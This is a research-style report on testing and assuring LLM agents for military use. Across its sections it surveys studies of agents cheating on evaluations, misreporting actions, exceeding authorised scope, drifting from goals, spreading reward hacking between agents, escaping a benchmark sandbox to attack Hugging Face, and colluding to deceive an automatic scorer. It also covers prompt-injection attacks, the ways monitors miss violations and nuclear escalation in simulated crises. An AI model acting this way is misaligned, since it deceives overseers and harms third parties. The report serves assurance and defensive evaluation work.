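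In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The scenarios have to include a way to cheat in order to measure cheating, so the rates probably overstate how often agents would cheat in routine work.

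*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. AISI gave the models rules and had them break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden string of characters. An automatic monitor then checked the record of each attempt for actions that broke the rules. The monitor may have missed some violations, so AISI treats its rates as minimums. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than ability.

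In AISI's most striking case, a setup error had made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Commanders will also unknowingly set impossible tasks, such as finding a launcher that left the area before the search began. The best result is then a report that the agent found nothing, but a poorly designed check will score that as a failure.

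Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is an unreliable safeguard. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some runs, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Forbidding cheating in the prompt reduces it but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, with one run for each combination, or 1,518 runs in total. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, and 37.1% of the tasks they passed involved cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5%. Even then, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four models a warning increased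 the cheating. With only 23 runs per model and prompt, an increase in one model could be chance, but the overall drop is too large for that. A headquarters that cannot accept the remaining 8.5% therefore has to enforce the rule in the orchestrator or the drone service.

Pressure to meet a target can also lead agents to break rules. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents 40 tasks, each with a performance indicator that created an incentive to ignore an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version of each task, the instructions demanded the result. In the other, the only pressure came from the indicator. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. When the researchers asked them separately, the models often labelled such actions unethical.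 A headquarters that rated its agents by launchers found per night would create the same kind of pressure.

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective over a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then exposed them to competing aims. All the models drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about the length of a novel. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the context became longer.

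Newer models resist this pressure better. But *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that many of them drifted from their goal when they continued the work of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A similar handover could occur in a headquarters if a new model took over an old model's log at a change of watch. Richard and colleagues warn that operational pressure could also shift the objectives of military agents.

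Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

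In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The 33% figure needs some caution, because Vaid had told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which comes close to inviting them to cheat. The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence, because the groups differed only in what the agents had seen. For a force that runs agents in teams, deleting a cheat from the shared record may therefore be as important as catching it.

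### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Such behaviour stopped the release of a major model in 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

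Poor results on both tests are worse than a poor result on one, because if an agent exceeds its scope and also misreports its actions, nobody may know what it has changed. The case shows that a newer model can be less obedient than an older one, so a force should not treat an upgrade as a routine software update. It doesn't show how often the model misbehaved, and a comparison with one predecessor is a weak basis for judging the danger. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed seven weeks later, had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

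### How far the cheating results apply outside tests

Many of these experiments come from cybersecurity tests, where the task is to break into systems. In such tests, the difference between an ingenious solution and a forbidden one can be small, and AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules. A model may also treat an obviously artificial task as a puzzle in which anything is allowed.

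Some of the behaviour has nevertheless reached real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack harmed the company, which had no part in the benchmark. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer, Faisal reports. In August, another British safety evaluation found agents taking unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

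Cheating is also hard to measure, because human inspectors and AI judges can both overlook it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the loopholes the testers thought of, but it does not cover unforeseen kinds of cheating, which would worry a commander most.

### Instructions hidden in data

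An agent that cheats is still pursuing the goal its user assigned, whereas in a prompt injection, text that the agent retrieves redirects it to someone else's goal.

This is possible because the officer's order, a patrol report and an intercepted message all reach the model as text in the same context. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's instructions priority, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, because a database can keep commands and data separate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models lack this separation and may never have it.

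Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work either, because military orders are documents. An agent carrying out paragraph three of an operations order must take instructions from retrieved text, so it has to judge which texts have authority, and it does this partly by how they are written.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) first described the indirect form of this attack, in which an attacker who never talks to the model influences it through material it retrieves. Researchers had until then mostly studied users who tried to manipulate a chatbot directly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. An AI agent that analyses intelligence is especially exposed, because the enemy wrote much of what it reads, such as intercepts and captured files.

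Success rates vary with the model and with how often the attacker can try. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) held with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful agent behaviour. About 62,000 worked, or one in 29. That total includes attempts in which people addressed the model directly. In the tracker's separate test of planted instructions, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed them in 94.3% of cases, apparently counting any success within 15 attempts, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, according to Faisal. Gemini models did much worse on cheating, so a good score on one test does not imply a good score on the other.

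In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others. But an enemy who can leave text in hundreds of places needs only one success, so the single-attempt rate is the wrong figure for a headquarters to rely on.

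Defences look better in tests than they are against a determined opponent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A supplier's result against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will hold up in war.

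Changing the agent's design can give firmer protection. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had one model write the plan from the user's request alone, before any outside text could reach it. A second model, without access to tools, read the outside material. Ordinary software tracked where each piece of data came from and blocked forbidden uses. The system completed 77% of tasks on a standard benchmark while guaranteeing protection against certain attacks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The loss could be greater in a launcher search, where the agent has to change its plan based on what it reads. Fixing the plan in advance also makes the agent more like a scripted workflow.

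### Compared with fooling a classifier

People could deceive military AI long before it could process written orders. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it as a different sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Researchers have known about such weaknesses since 2013 but still have no general solution, so this problem may be no closer to being solved than newer ones.

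A deceived agent can do more harm than a deceived classifier, and the deception is harder to discover. If stickers on a stop sign fool a classifier, an analyst who looks at the picture will usually see them. An officer might have to open hundreds of source documents to find the text that misled an agent. The effect of injected text can also last beyond the task if the agent stores a false conclusion in its memory.

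Fooling a classifier usually requires some knowledge of that model or a similar one, and the attack affects only what the camera captures. A prompt injection is written in ordinary language, which every LLM can process. An agent that uses a classifier as a tool is open to both attacks, and an attacker can combine them. For example, a decoy truck can provide a false image while a planted report explains it.

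### Escalation in simulated crises

In a simulated crisis, the rules of the game permit every option, and researchers observe which one a model prefers.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations of eight fictional nations over 14 turns. In each run, one model played all eight nations. On each turn the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. Each of the five models played three scenarios, which began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was GPT-4-Base, which lacks the safety training of the commercial GPT-4. No military is likely to field that version, and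 the other four models are now obsolete.

Newer models have also escalated in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Before each move, the model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or surrendered, although the rules allowed it.

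A planning agent with the same tendency might leave concessions off the list of options it gives a commander. But Payne's models were playing to win, and an agent that has to list all the options might include concessions.

### Prompts, scoring and rules

Critics object that such results partly reflect how the researchers built the game. Rivera and colleagues calculated an escalation score that gave a nuclear action 60 points, other violent escalation 28 and a de-escalating act minus 2. It takes 30 de-escalating acts to offset one nuclear action, and a different scale could change which model looks most dangerous. The number of nuclear strikes doesn't depend on the scale, so it is a better figure to quote.

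In Payne's games, the rules had a large effect on escalation. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. When it knew which turn would be the last, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the games. Random accidents, which could make an action more severe than the model had intended, occurred in 86% of the games, so some of the escalation was unintended. Real crises also have deadlines and accidents, but in these games the designer decided how many there would be.

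Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, added two simple interventions that needed no technical skill to the game Rivera and colleagues had designed. Escalation fell substantially throughout the game, and they concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result weakens the idea that models have a fixed tendency to escalate. But if a small change by the user can reduce escalation, another can presumably increase it, and an officer under pressure may not know which one they have made.

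The evidence on human players is mixed. Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon war game that included the real secretary of defense, ended in a massive nuclear exchange, according to Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) found from the records of older American war games that senior officials were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's figure of 20 games out of 21 seems high beside Pauly's finding, but the people and models played different games with different rules, so their rates are not directly comparable.

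*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and language models more directly. In a fictional crisis between the United States and China, 214 national security experts played in teams, and language models simulated the same kind of teams. Models and experts agreed on the broad direction but differed significantly in individual actions and in how aggressive they were. The models' choices also changed depending on whether they decided directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. A simulated staff may therefore lack the disagreement that a commander needs from a real one. The study used GPT-3.5 and later versions of GPT-4, and repeating it with current models would be more useful than running another game without people.

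In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios, without a game, and recorded which response each one recommended. As with cheating, the models clearly differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1 model favoured escalation more than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

### Which results concern agents

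The tests of cheating and prompt injection mostly concern agents in the full sense, while the escalation studies mostly do not.

| Experiments | What the AI could do | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, AISI, Kouremetis, Li and colleagues | Take many steps and use tools that changed a test system | Agents |
| Vaid | Submit work and read what other agents had submitted | Agents in groups |
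| Arike and colleagues | Take many steps in a simulated job | Agents |
| Prompt injection tests | Use tools and read outside material | Mostly agents |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Label an image | Classifier |
| Rivera and colleagues, Payne | Choose repeated moves in a game, without outside tools | Between a text generator and an agent |
| Lamparth and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues | Answer questions about a described crisis | Text generators |

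Army Cyber Command's agents work on computer networks, so the cheating results are most relevant to them. The escalation results apply more directly to an officer who asks a chat tool for advice in a crisis. Unlike the models Payne tested, an agent could query a database, request a reconnaissance flight or ask its commander what an ambiguous order meant. The extra information might make it less likely to escalate, or might give it more reasons to strike first. Testing this would require a crisis game in which the models can look for evidence before they choose and some of that evidence is false.

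## Testing agents before and after they enter service

The experiments on cheating, prompt injection and escalation used commercial models and artificial tasks. A force that wants to field an agent has to find out whether its own test results will hold for the system its staff use. Testers have a well-established argument that a classifier's test results will hold in service, but parts of that argument fail for an agent.

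### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to field "in a defined operational context", according to *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon. The case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two.

For a classifier, the claim might be that it detects at least 90% of missile launchers in summer satellite images of a certain region. The evidence might be a test in which it found 950 of 1,000 launchers, which puts the true rate within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. The argument is that the test images came from the same satellites, season and region, and that the installed model is the one that was tested. If the force then moves to a snow-covered region, the test result is still accurate, but it doesn't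 show how well the classifier performs there.

A passed test supports a claim about a fielded system only as far as the test matches the system's use in service. Richard and colleagues name four things that have to match: the system itself, the conditions, the cases sampled, and the measures used. An organisation that never checks this match can have many passed tests and no good reason to expect the same results in service. Richard and colleagues consider this a bigger danger with agents than missing tests, because the paperwork looks complete.

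*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) sets a stricter standard, requiring the assurance argument to be "indefeasible", a term from philosophy for a justification that no further true fact would overturn. This is hard to meet even for a system that never changes. It is harder for an agent that collects new information every day, because the agent keeps producing facts that nobody could have considered during testing.

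The problem is older than LLM agents. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) concluded that traditional comprehensive testing was impractical or impossible for systems whose response to the same input can change over time. For Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that include machine learning. One covers how a system changes over time, and another covers "argument defeaters", reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

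### A review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues examined what established test methods assume about the system under test. They screened 26 documents, mostly from Western defence ministries and their advisers, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what the practice examined, at which stage of a system's life, and by what criterion. They then identified each method's assumptions. They also interviewed about a dozen people, selected through personal contacts, who work in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

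The paper then compares these assumptions with seven properties of agents. An agent keeps a memory across sessions, changes its priorities without instruction, and gains connections to new tools after approval. It devises actions that nobody listed beforehand and chooses its own sources. Small differences between runs accumulate with each step, and the agent may delegate work to other agents in ordinary language.

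The comparison produced eight assumptions in four groups, all of which these properties weaken.

| Group | What testers assume | Main properties that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Unlisted actions |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs when they design the test | Choice of sources, new connections |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | New connections |
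| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Accumulating differences, memory |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory, new connections |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Changing priorities, unlisted actions |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Delegation, memory |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and can intervene in time | Most of the seven |

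Richard and colleagues inferred the effect of each property, without running experiments, from descriptions of agents and of test methods, most of which predate military agents. Their study is good evidence that the usual argument has gaps, but it does not show how often those gaps have caused a tested agent to go wrong. They also leave most questions about the human supervisor to later research.

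### Designing a test in advance

No tester can try every input, so testers group inputs that should lead to the same kind of behaviour and sample from each group. For a classifier, the groups might be launchers in the open, launchers under nets, and fuel trucks, each by day and by night. The classifier only returns labels and scores, so a tester who knows the correct label can mark every answer.

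An agent combines its permitted actions in ways that nobody has listed. A conventional test method would group the agent's proposals to move either a maintenance unit or the unit screening the main attack as "unit reassignments", and might test only the harmless one. Testers could define finer groups, but they cannot know which distinctions matter until they see what the agent does.

Testers also choose the images for a classifier, so they can show it the same pictures with and without fog and attribute any difference in its results to the fog. An agent, however, responds to fog by seeking information elsewhere. Richard and colleagues' naval agent, which maintains a picture of the sea for successive watches, decides which ships, aircraft and submarines to query based on where it sees gaps in that picture. In fog it might rely more on radar and less on aircraft. If its picture became less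 accurate, the testers could not easily tell whether the cause was the fog or the choice of sources. The agent also decides which gaps need filling, so the completeness of its picture depends partly on its own judgement of what is missing.

A classifier connects to a few systems that rarely change, receiving images and sending boxes that mark detected objects to a map. An agent may be given a new database or partner after it has been approved. For example, an ally in a coalition headquarters might connect its own agent, which follows different rules of engagement and secrecy. The approved list of connections would then be out of date, and so would the understanding of which country is responsible for what, even though no national authority may have decided to change those responsibilities.

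Classifiers don't fully meet these assumptions either. An enemy can invent a new kind of camouflage that existing test sets don't contain. But a tester can add pictures of it and run the test again, and the classifier will still use the same sources as before.

### Two staffs and a change of watch

A classifier normally gives the same image the same score each time. Its score for one image does not affect its score for the next, so testers can treat a thousand varied images as a thousand separate pieces of evidence.

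An agent may behave differently even when its inputs are identical. Richard and colleagues describe two staffs who give the same planning agent the same problem and get different options, though neither staff has made a mistake. The agent takes a slightly different early step each time, and every later step builds on it. The planning time can differ too, so one commander may have a plan in 40 minutes while the other waits three hours.

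An agent can write different plans for the same task, as two human staffs would, and this variety can be useful when a commander wants alternatives. But if neighbouring headquarters use the same agent, they may expect its plans to agree. One plan might have a brigade cross a river on the second day, while the other depends on the bridge being free until the fourth. Each plan could pass review on its own, so testers have to run the agent many times and measure how much its plans and completion times vary.

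Testers also have to prevent one trial from influencing the next. Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 trial searches. If the trials are independent, its true success rate is probably between about 70% and 97%. If the agent carries notes from one trial into the next, the trials tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence about that rate. When every pair of *n* trials has correlation ρ, the trials provide as much information about the average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 trials and a correlation of 0.2, that is about four. Adding more trials hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent trials can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

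Testers can avoid correlation between trials by restoring the same memory before each one. The result then applies only to an agent with that memory, which is a problem if the agent will spend months in service adding notes to its memory.

The naval agent's behaviour moves away from what testers saw, even though its software version, model and settings have not changed. It passes unmarked inferences from one watch to the next, which did not exist during testing but now affect which ships it queries and how it interprets a new contact. Test rules call for a new test after a declared change, but there has been no change to declare, so the records still show an approved, unchanged system.

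The navy could keep the old evidence valid by freezing or erasing the agent's memory, but relieving officers would then no longer inherit an up-to-date picture, which is partly why the navy wanted the agent. It might be better to keep the agent's observations from one watch to the next and make it derive its inferences again, although this would take time and could lose a sound inference about a submarine that has since gone silent.

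Classifiers also lose accuracy in service when conditions change, so most current monitoring checks whether incoming data still resemble the training data. Such monitoring would miss the naval agent's problem, because the radar data could look exactly as they did during testing.

Agents are also harder to test because their priorities are supposed to change. A classifier built to find launchers always has the same task, whereas an agent should reprioritise when new intelligence arrives. It may also reprioritise because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the resulting order to a unit can be the same in either case. Experiments have shown that models sometimes drift from their goals, but testers have no standard criterion for distinguishing drift from sensible adaptation.

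### Tested parts and untested teams

Engineers usually test components first, then groups of components, then the whole system. This saves effort because tests at each level can rely on results from the level below. A classifier suits this approach because it receives images and returns bounding boxes, both in fixed formats, so its detection rate should be much the same after engineers connect it to a map display.

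When agents work in a team, one agent may receive text that another has just written, which the receiving agent's testers never saw and whose possible contents they cannot list. Richard and colleagues' planner uses three agents, for supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each may return a plan that is sound on its own but assumes different positions and timetables for the same forces than the other plans do. No test of a single agent could find this fault, because it appears only when the planner combines the plans. Officers from the three branches might have noticed it while arguing over the draft, but the planner has replaced those discussions.

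Models that test as safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests when attacked separately. Together they produced unsafe output in 43% of cases. The experiment is a poor estimate of the risk in a headquarters, because the attacker chose the combination to do harm.

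Testing every possible team quickly becomes impractical. Ten agents with three possible settings each can form 59,049 combinations. Software testers often cover every *pair* of settings instead, which takes only about 15 tests. That works if most faults come from two settings that clash. Nobody has established that this is true of agents, and the three incompatible plans suggest that some faults involve more than two.

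Even a test of the full team may not show which team of agents is better. In a study that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A force could therefore buy a more elaborate team because of a difference that would disappear if the tests were repeated.

### Claims that testers can still support

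Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims such as "this agent plans reliably". They propose ten narrower claims that testers could support once the methods mature. These claims rely mainly on four ideas.

Developers of self-driving cars declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may operate, then test it across that range. A headquarters could similarly declare that its agent can find launchers in one region, using five named databases and one drone flight, when the last sighting is less than 12 hours old. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with bodies, recommends that such a claim also include the model version and the system's authority. Unlike bad weather, an enemy who learns the limits of the agent's mission will deliberately try to operate outside them. Testers therefore also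 have to check whether the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation and return the task to the staff.

Testers can check an agent's whole trajectory, which is the full sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. In the launcher search, the agent wrongly excluded the west bank because of a bad note about a bridge. If the launcher had been in the east, a test that checked only the reported position would have passed the agent and left the bad note in its memory. Testers can instead write rules that every run must satisfy, such as "no drone request before a search of the reports" or "no excluded area without two sources". Software can check these rules even when two runs differ in their wording and steps.

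Rules cannot cover every judgement, so testers also use language models to read and score trajectories. Some of these judges have come close to human reliability on software tasks, but none of those compared with expert ratings in one study did well on every type of task. When researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to pick out runs for a person to examine, not to certify a system.

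A program can enforce some constraints on an agent by checking each tool call before it takes effect, for example to block a second drone flight. Engineers can test that program by conventional methods, and the results still hold if the model is replaced, because the check does not depend on how the model reasons. These tests probably provide the strongest evidence available for an agent. But the program can enforce only rules that somebody can state exactly. A ban on any flight that would alert the crew, for instance, requires a judgement that no simple rule contains.

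Testers repeat a task with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the runs differ. The force can then set an acceptable range, such as 19 of 20 searches finishing within two hours and using no more than one flight. Without this baseline, nobody can tell later whether a strange result is ordinary variation or a sign that the agent has changed.

When the agent leaves its normal range, testers have to find out why. They can record a run and replay it with the same tool results, or change one item in memory and keep everything else the same. If the launcher agent searches the west bank once testers remove the note about the bridge, that note was the cause. This works only if the agent recorded each note's source when writing it, and Richard and colleagues found little sign that deployed systems do so.

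For a team of agents, testers can plant a known mistake in one message, such as changing "possibly damaged" to "closed", and follow it through the team to see whether any later agent questions it. This shows at which handovers the agents catch errors and at which they make them sound more certain. It cannot show how the team will react to mistakes the testers did not anticipate.

### Evidence with an expiry date

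In conventional procurement, testers report their findings and a senior official decides whether to field the system, weighing the results against need, cost and schedule. Richard and colleagues argue that this official must keep revisiting the decision for an agent, because some evidence about it can only come from service. Each piece of evidence would expire under specified conditions, and a named person would be responsible for any remaining doubt.

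Other industries already do parts of this. Nuclear plants undergo periodic safety reviews, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices obtain approval in advance for a defined range of later changes. For the launcher agent, a headquarters might draw up a schedule like this:

| Event | Results that expire | Results that remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | Success rates, variation between runs, resistance to planted instructions | Tests of the classifier and of the software limit on flights |
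| Another database | Tests of how the agent chooses and uses sources | Tests of the classifier and of the limit on flights |
| A month of stored notes | Success rates measured with an empty memory, as a guide to current performance | The same rates, as a baseline for comparison |
| A second agent | Success rates for the whole search | Tests of each agent alone, as partial evidence |
| Decoys with radio transmitters | Success rates against the enemy's old methods | Tests of the limit on flights |

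A calendar date is also necessary, because a gradual change may never trigger any of these conditions.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) is stricter and lets no evidence carry over from one deployment to another. This protects a headquarters from relying on tests of an agent that had different tools and faced a different enemy. But it would also make every headquarters repeat tests that do not depend on its circumstances, such as those of the flight limit in an identical drone service. A sensible rule would let such results carry over and require new tests of the agent's choices.

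Evidence from service also has to be traceable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes judging this evidence by how recent and authentic it is and whether it can be matched to a system version. If an agent has a memory, the record should also include what the agent had stored at the time, because testers can't reconstruct the system that produced the result from the version number alone.

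One way to measure the effect of memory is to keep a copy of the agent exactly as it was at approval. Staff periodically give the copy and the working agent the same sample of real inputs and compare what they do. A growing difference would suggest that accumulated memory is changing the working agent's behavior. The change might be an improvement, since the working agent has information about the area that the copy lacks, so someone still has to review the cases where the two differ.

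Automatic monitors can watch the agent between such comparisons. The research system MI9 compares the agent's current mix of actions with its earlier mix using Jensen-Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2, this measure is 0 for identical mixes and at most 1. If the agent used to request a drone in 10% of searches and now does so in 30%, the divergence is about 0.05. Operators cannot tell from that number whether the agent has become careless or the enemy has moved into a forest where satellites detect less.

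Monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor checks 20 independent measures each day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will raise one false alarm a day on average, and officers will soon stop reading its alarms. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, so it also needs a fixed reference, such as the approved copy.

The assurance case has to keep up with these changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume that the system and the body of evidence are fairly stable and that people manage each change. With agents, AI tools may select or summarise the evidence, and changes may come too fast for people to update the argument by hand. Using another AI to update it would save time, but someone would have to check that AI for errors too.

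American policy makes testing harder by shortening the time available for it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, including some for testing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said barriers such as test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks". Meanwhile, the Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing" for Agent Network.

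Thirty days is short, but it is long enough to test some claims about an agent. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of runs, testers need about 300 independent runs without a violation, because an agent with a 1% violation rate would have only about a 5% chance of completing them all cleanly. If each run takes two hours, the test takes 25 days on one installation, or 2.5 days on ten. Exercises with real officers and drones can't be run in parallel like these simulations, so a force could meet the deadline for simple claims that simulated runs can test and still have little evidence on the others when the new model arrives.

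Delays in approving fixes can also cause harm. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems while critical fixes waited for approval. If expiry rules distinguished small repairs from model changes, a force could install the repairs quickly and still retest the agent when its model changed.

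### Whether continuous authorisation already does this

Richard and colleagues used only public documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also acknowledge that formal documents under-represent the practical work of test teams and software developers. A Pentagon software manager could reply that repeated approval is not new, because the department already has continuous authorisation.

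Military software in the United States needs an Authorization to Operate, in which an official accepts the security risk of using it. Traditionally, this approval covers the software as it stood on a certain date. In 2018, the Air Force software unit Kessel Run obtained approval for its development process instead, so that it could release checked updates without a new authorisation for each one. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) set department-wide conditions for this kind of approval. A continuous authorisation has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required security, but the department can revoke it.

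Much of the Department of Defense's continuous testing of software resembles what an agent needs. The department's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* (2024) require automatic triggers with approved thresholds, and a problem beyond those thresholds can reopen the authorisation. An outside team must also try to break into the system every year. Continuous testing also extends beyond security. The department's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) guides government test teams in planning and carrying out developmental testing as one continuous activity while software changes.

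The authorisation, however, is about cybersecurity. The 2022 memo requires continuous monitoring of security controls, active defence against attackers, and a secure process for building software. The naval agent could meet all three requirements and still pass on a wrong inference about a submarine, because such an error can occur without an attack or a flaw in the code. The agent's memory also changes outside the development process, so the checks on each software update would not cover its new notes.

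Practice also falls short of the policy. Carroll found that continuous monitoring "is rarely achieved" and that officials usually grant approvals for one to three years, then review each system when its approval expires. One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. Programmes must report "significant" changes, but the rules do not define the word precisely. Carroll relied on documents and practitioners' accounts because she found no consistent data on how long approvals take, so her study cannot show how widespread each problem is. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in 2026 that the department was overhauling the process and replacing periodic checks with continuous monitoring, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

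The reply is therefore right that existing monitoring systems could be extended to agents. A programme with working dashboards, triggers and a power to revoke approval could add measures of the agent's behaviour, such as how often it requests a drone, which sources it ignores, and how far it differs from its approved copy. That would be cheaper than building a separate system for agents. Someone would still have to decide how large a change in behaviour should end the agent's authorisation, and Richard and colleagues list that threshold among the main open research questions.

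## Command when subordinates include software agents

Approval to field an agent allows a headquarters to use it but does not settle what the agent may decide during an operation. This question hardly arises with a classifier or a text generator, because officers make every choice between one output and the next. An agent makes some of those choices itself, so a commander must decide which ones to delegate and how to word the agent's instructions.

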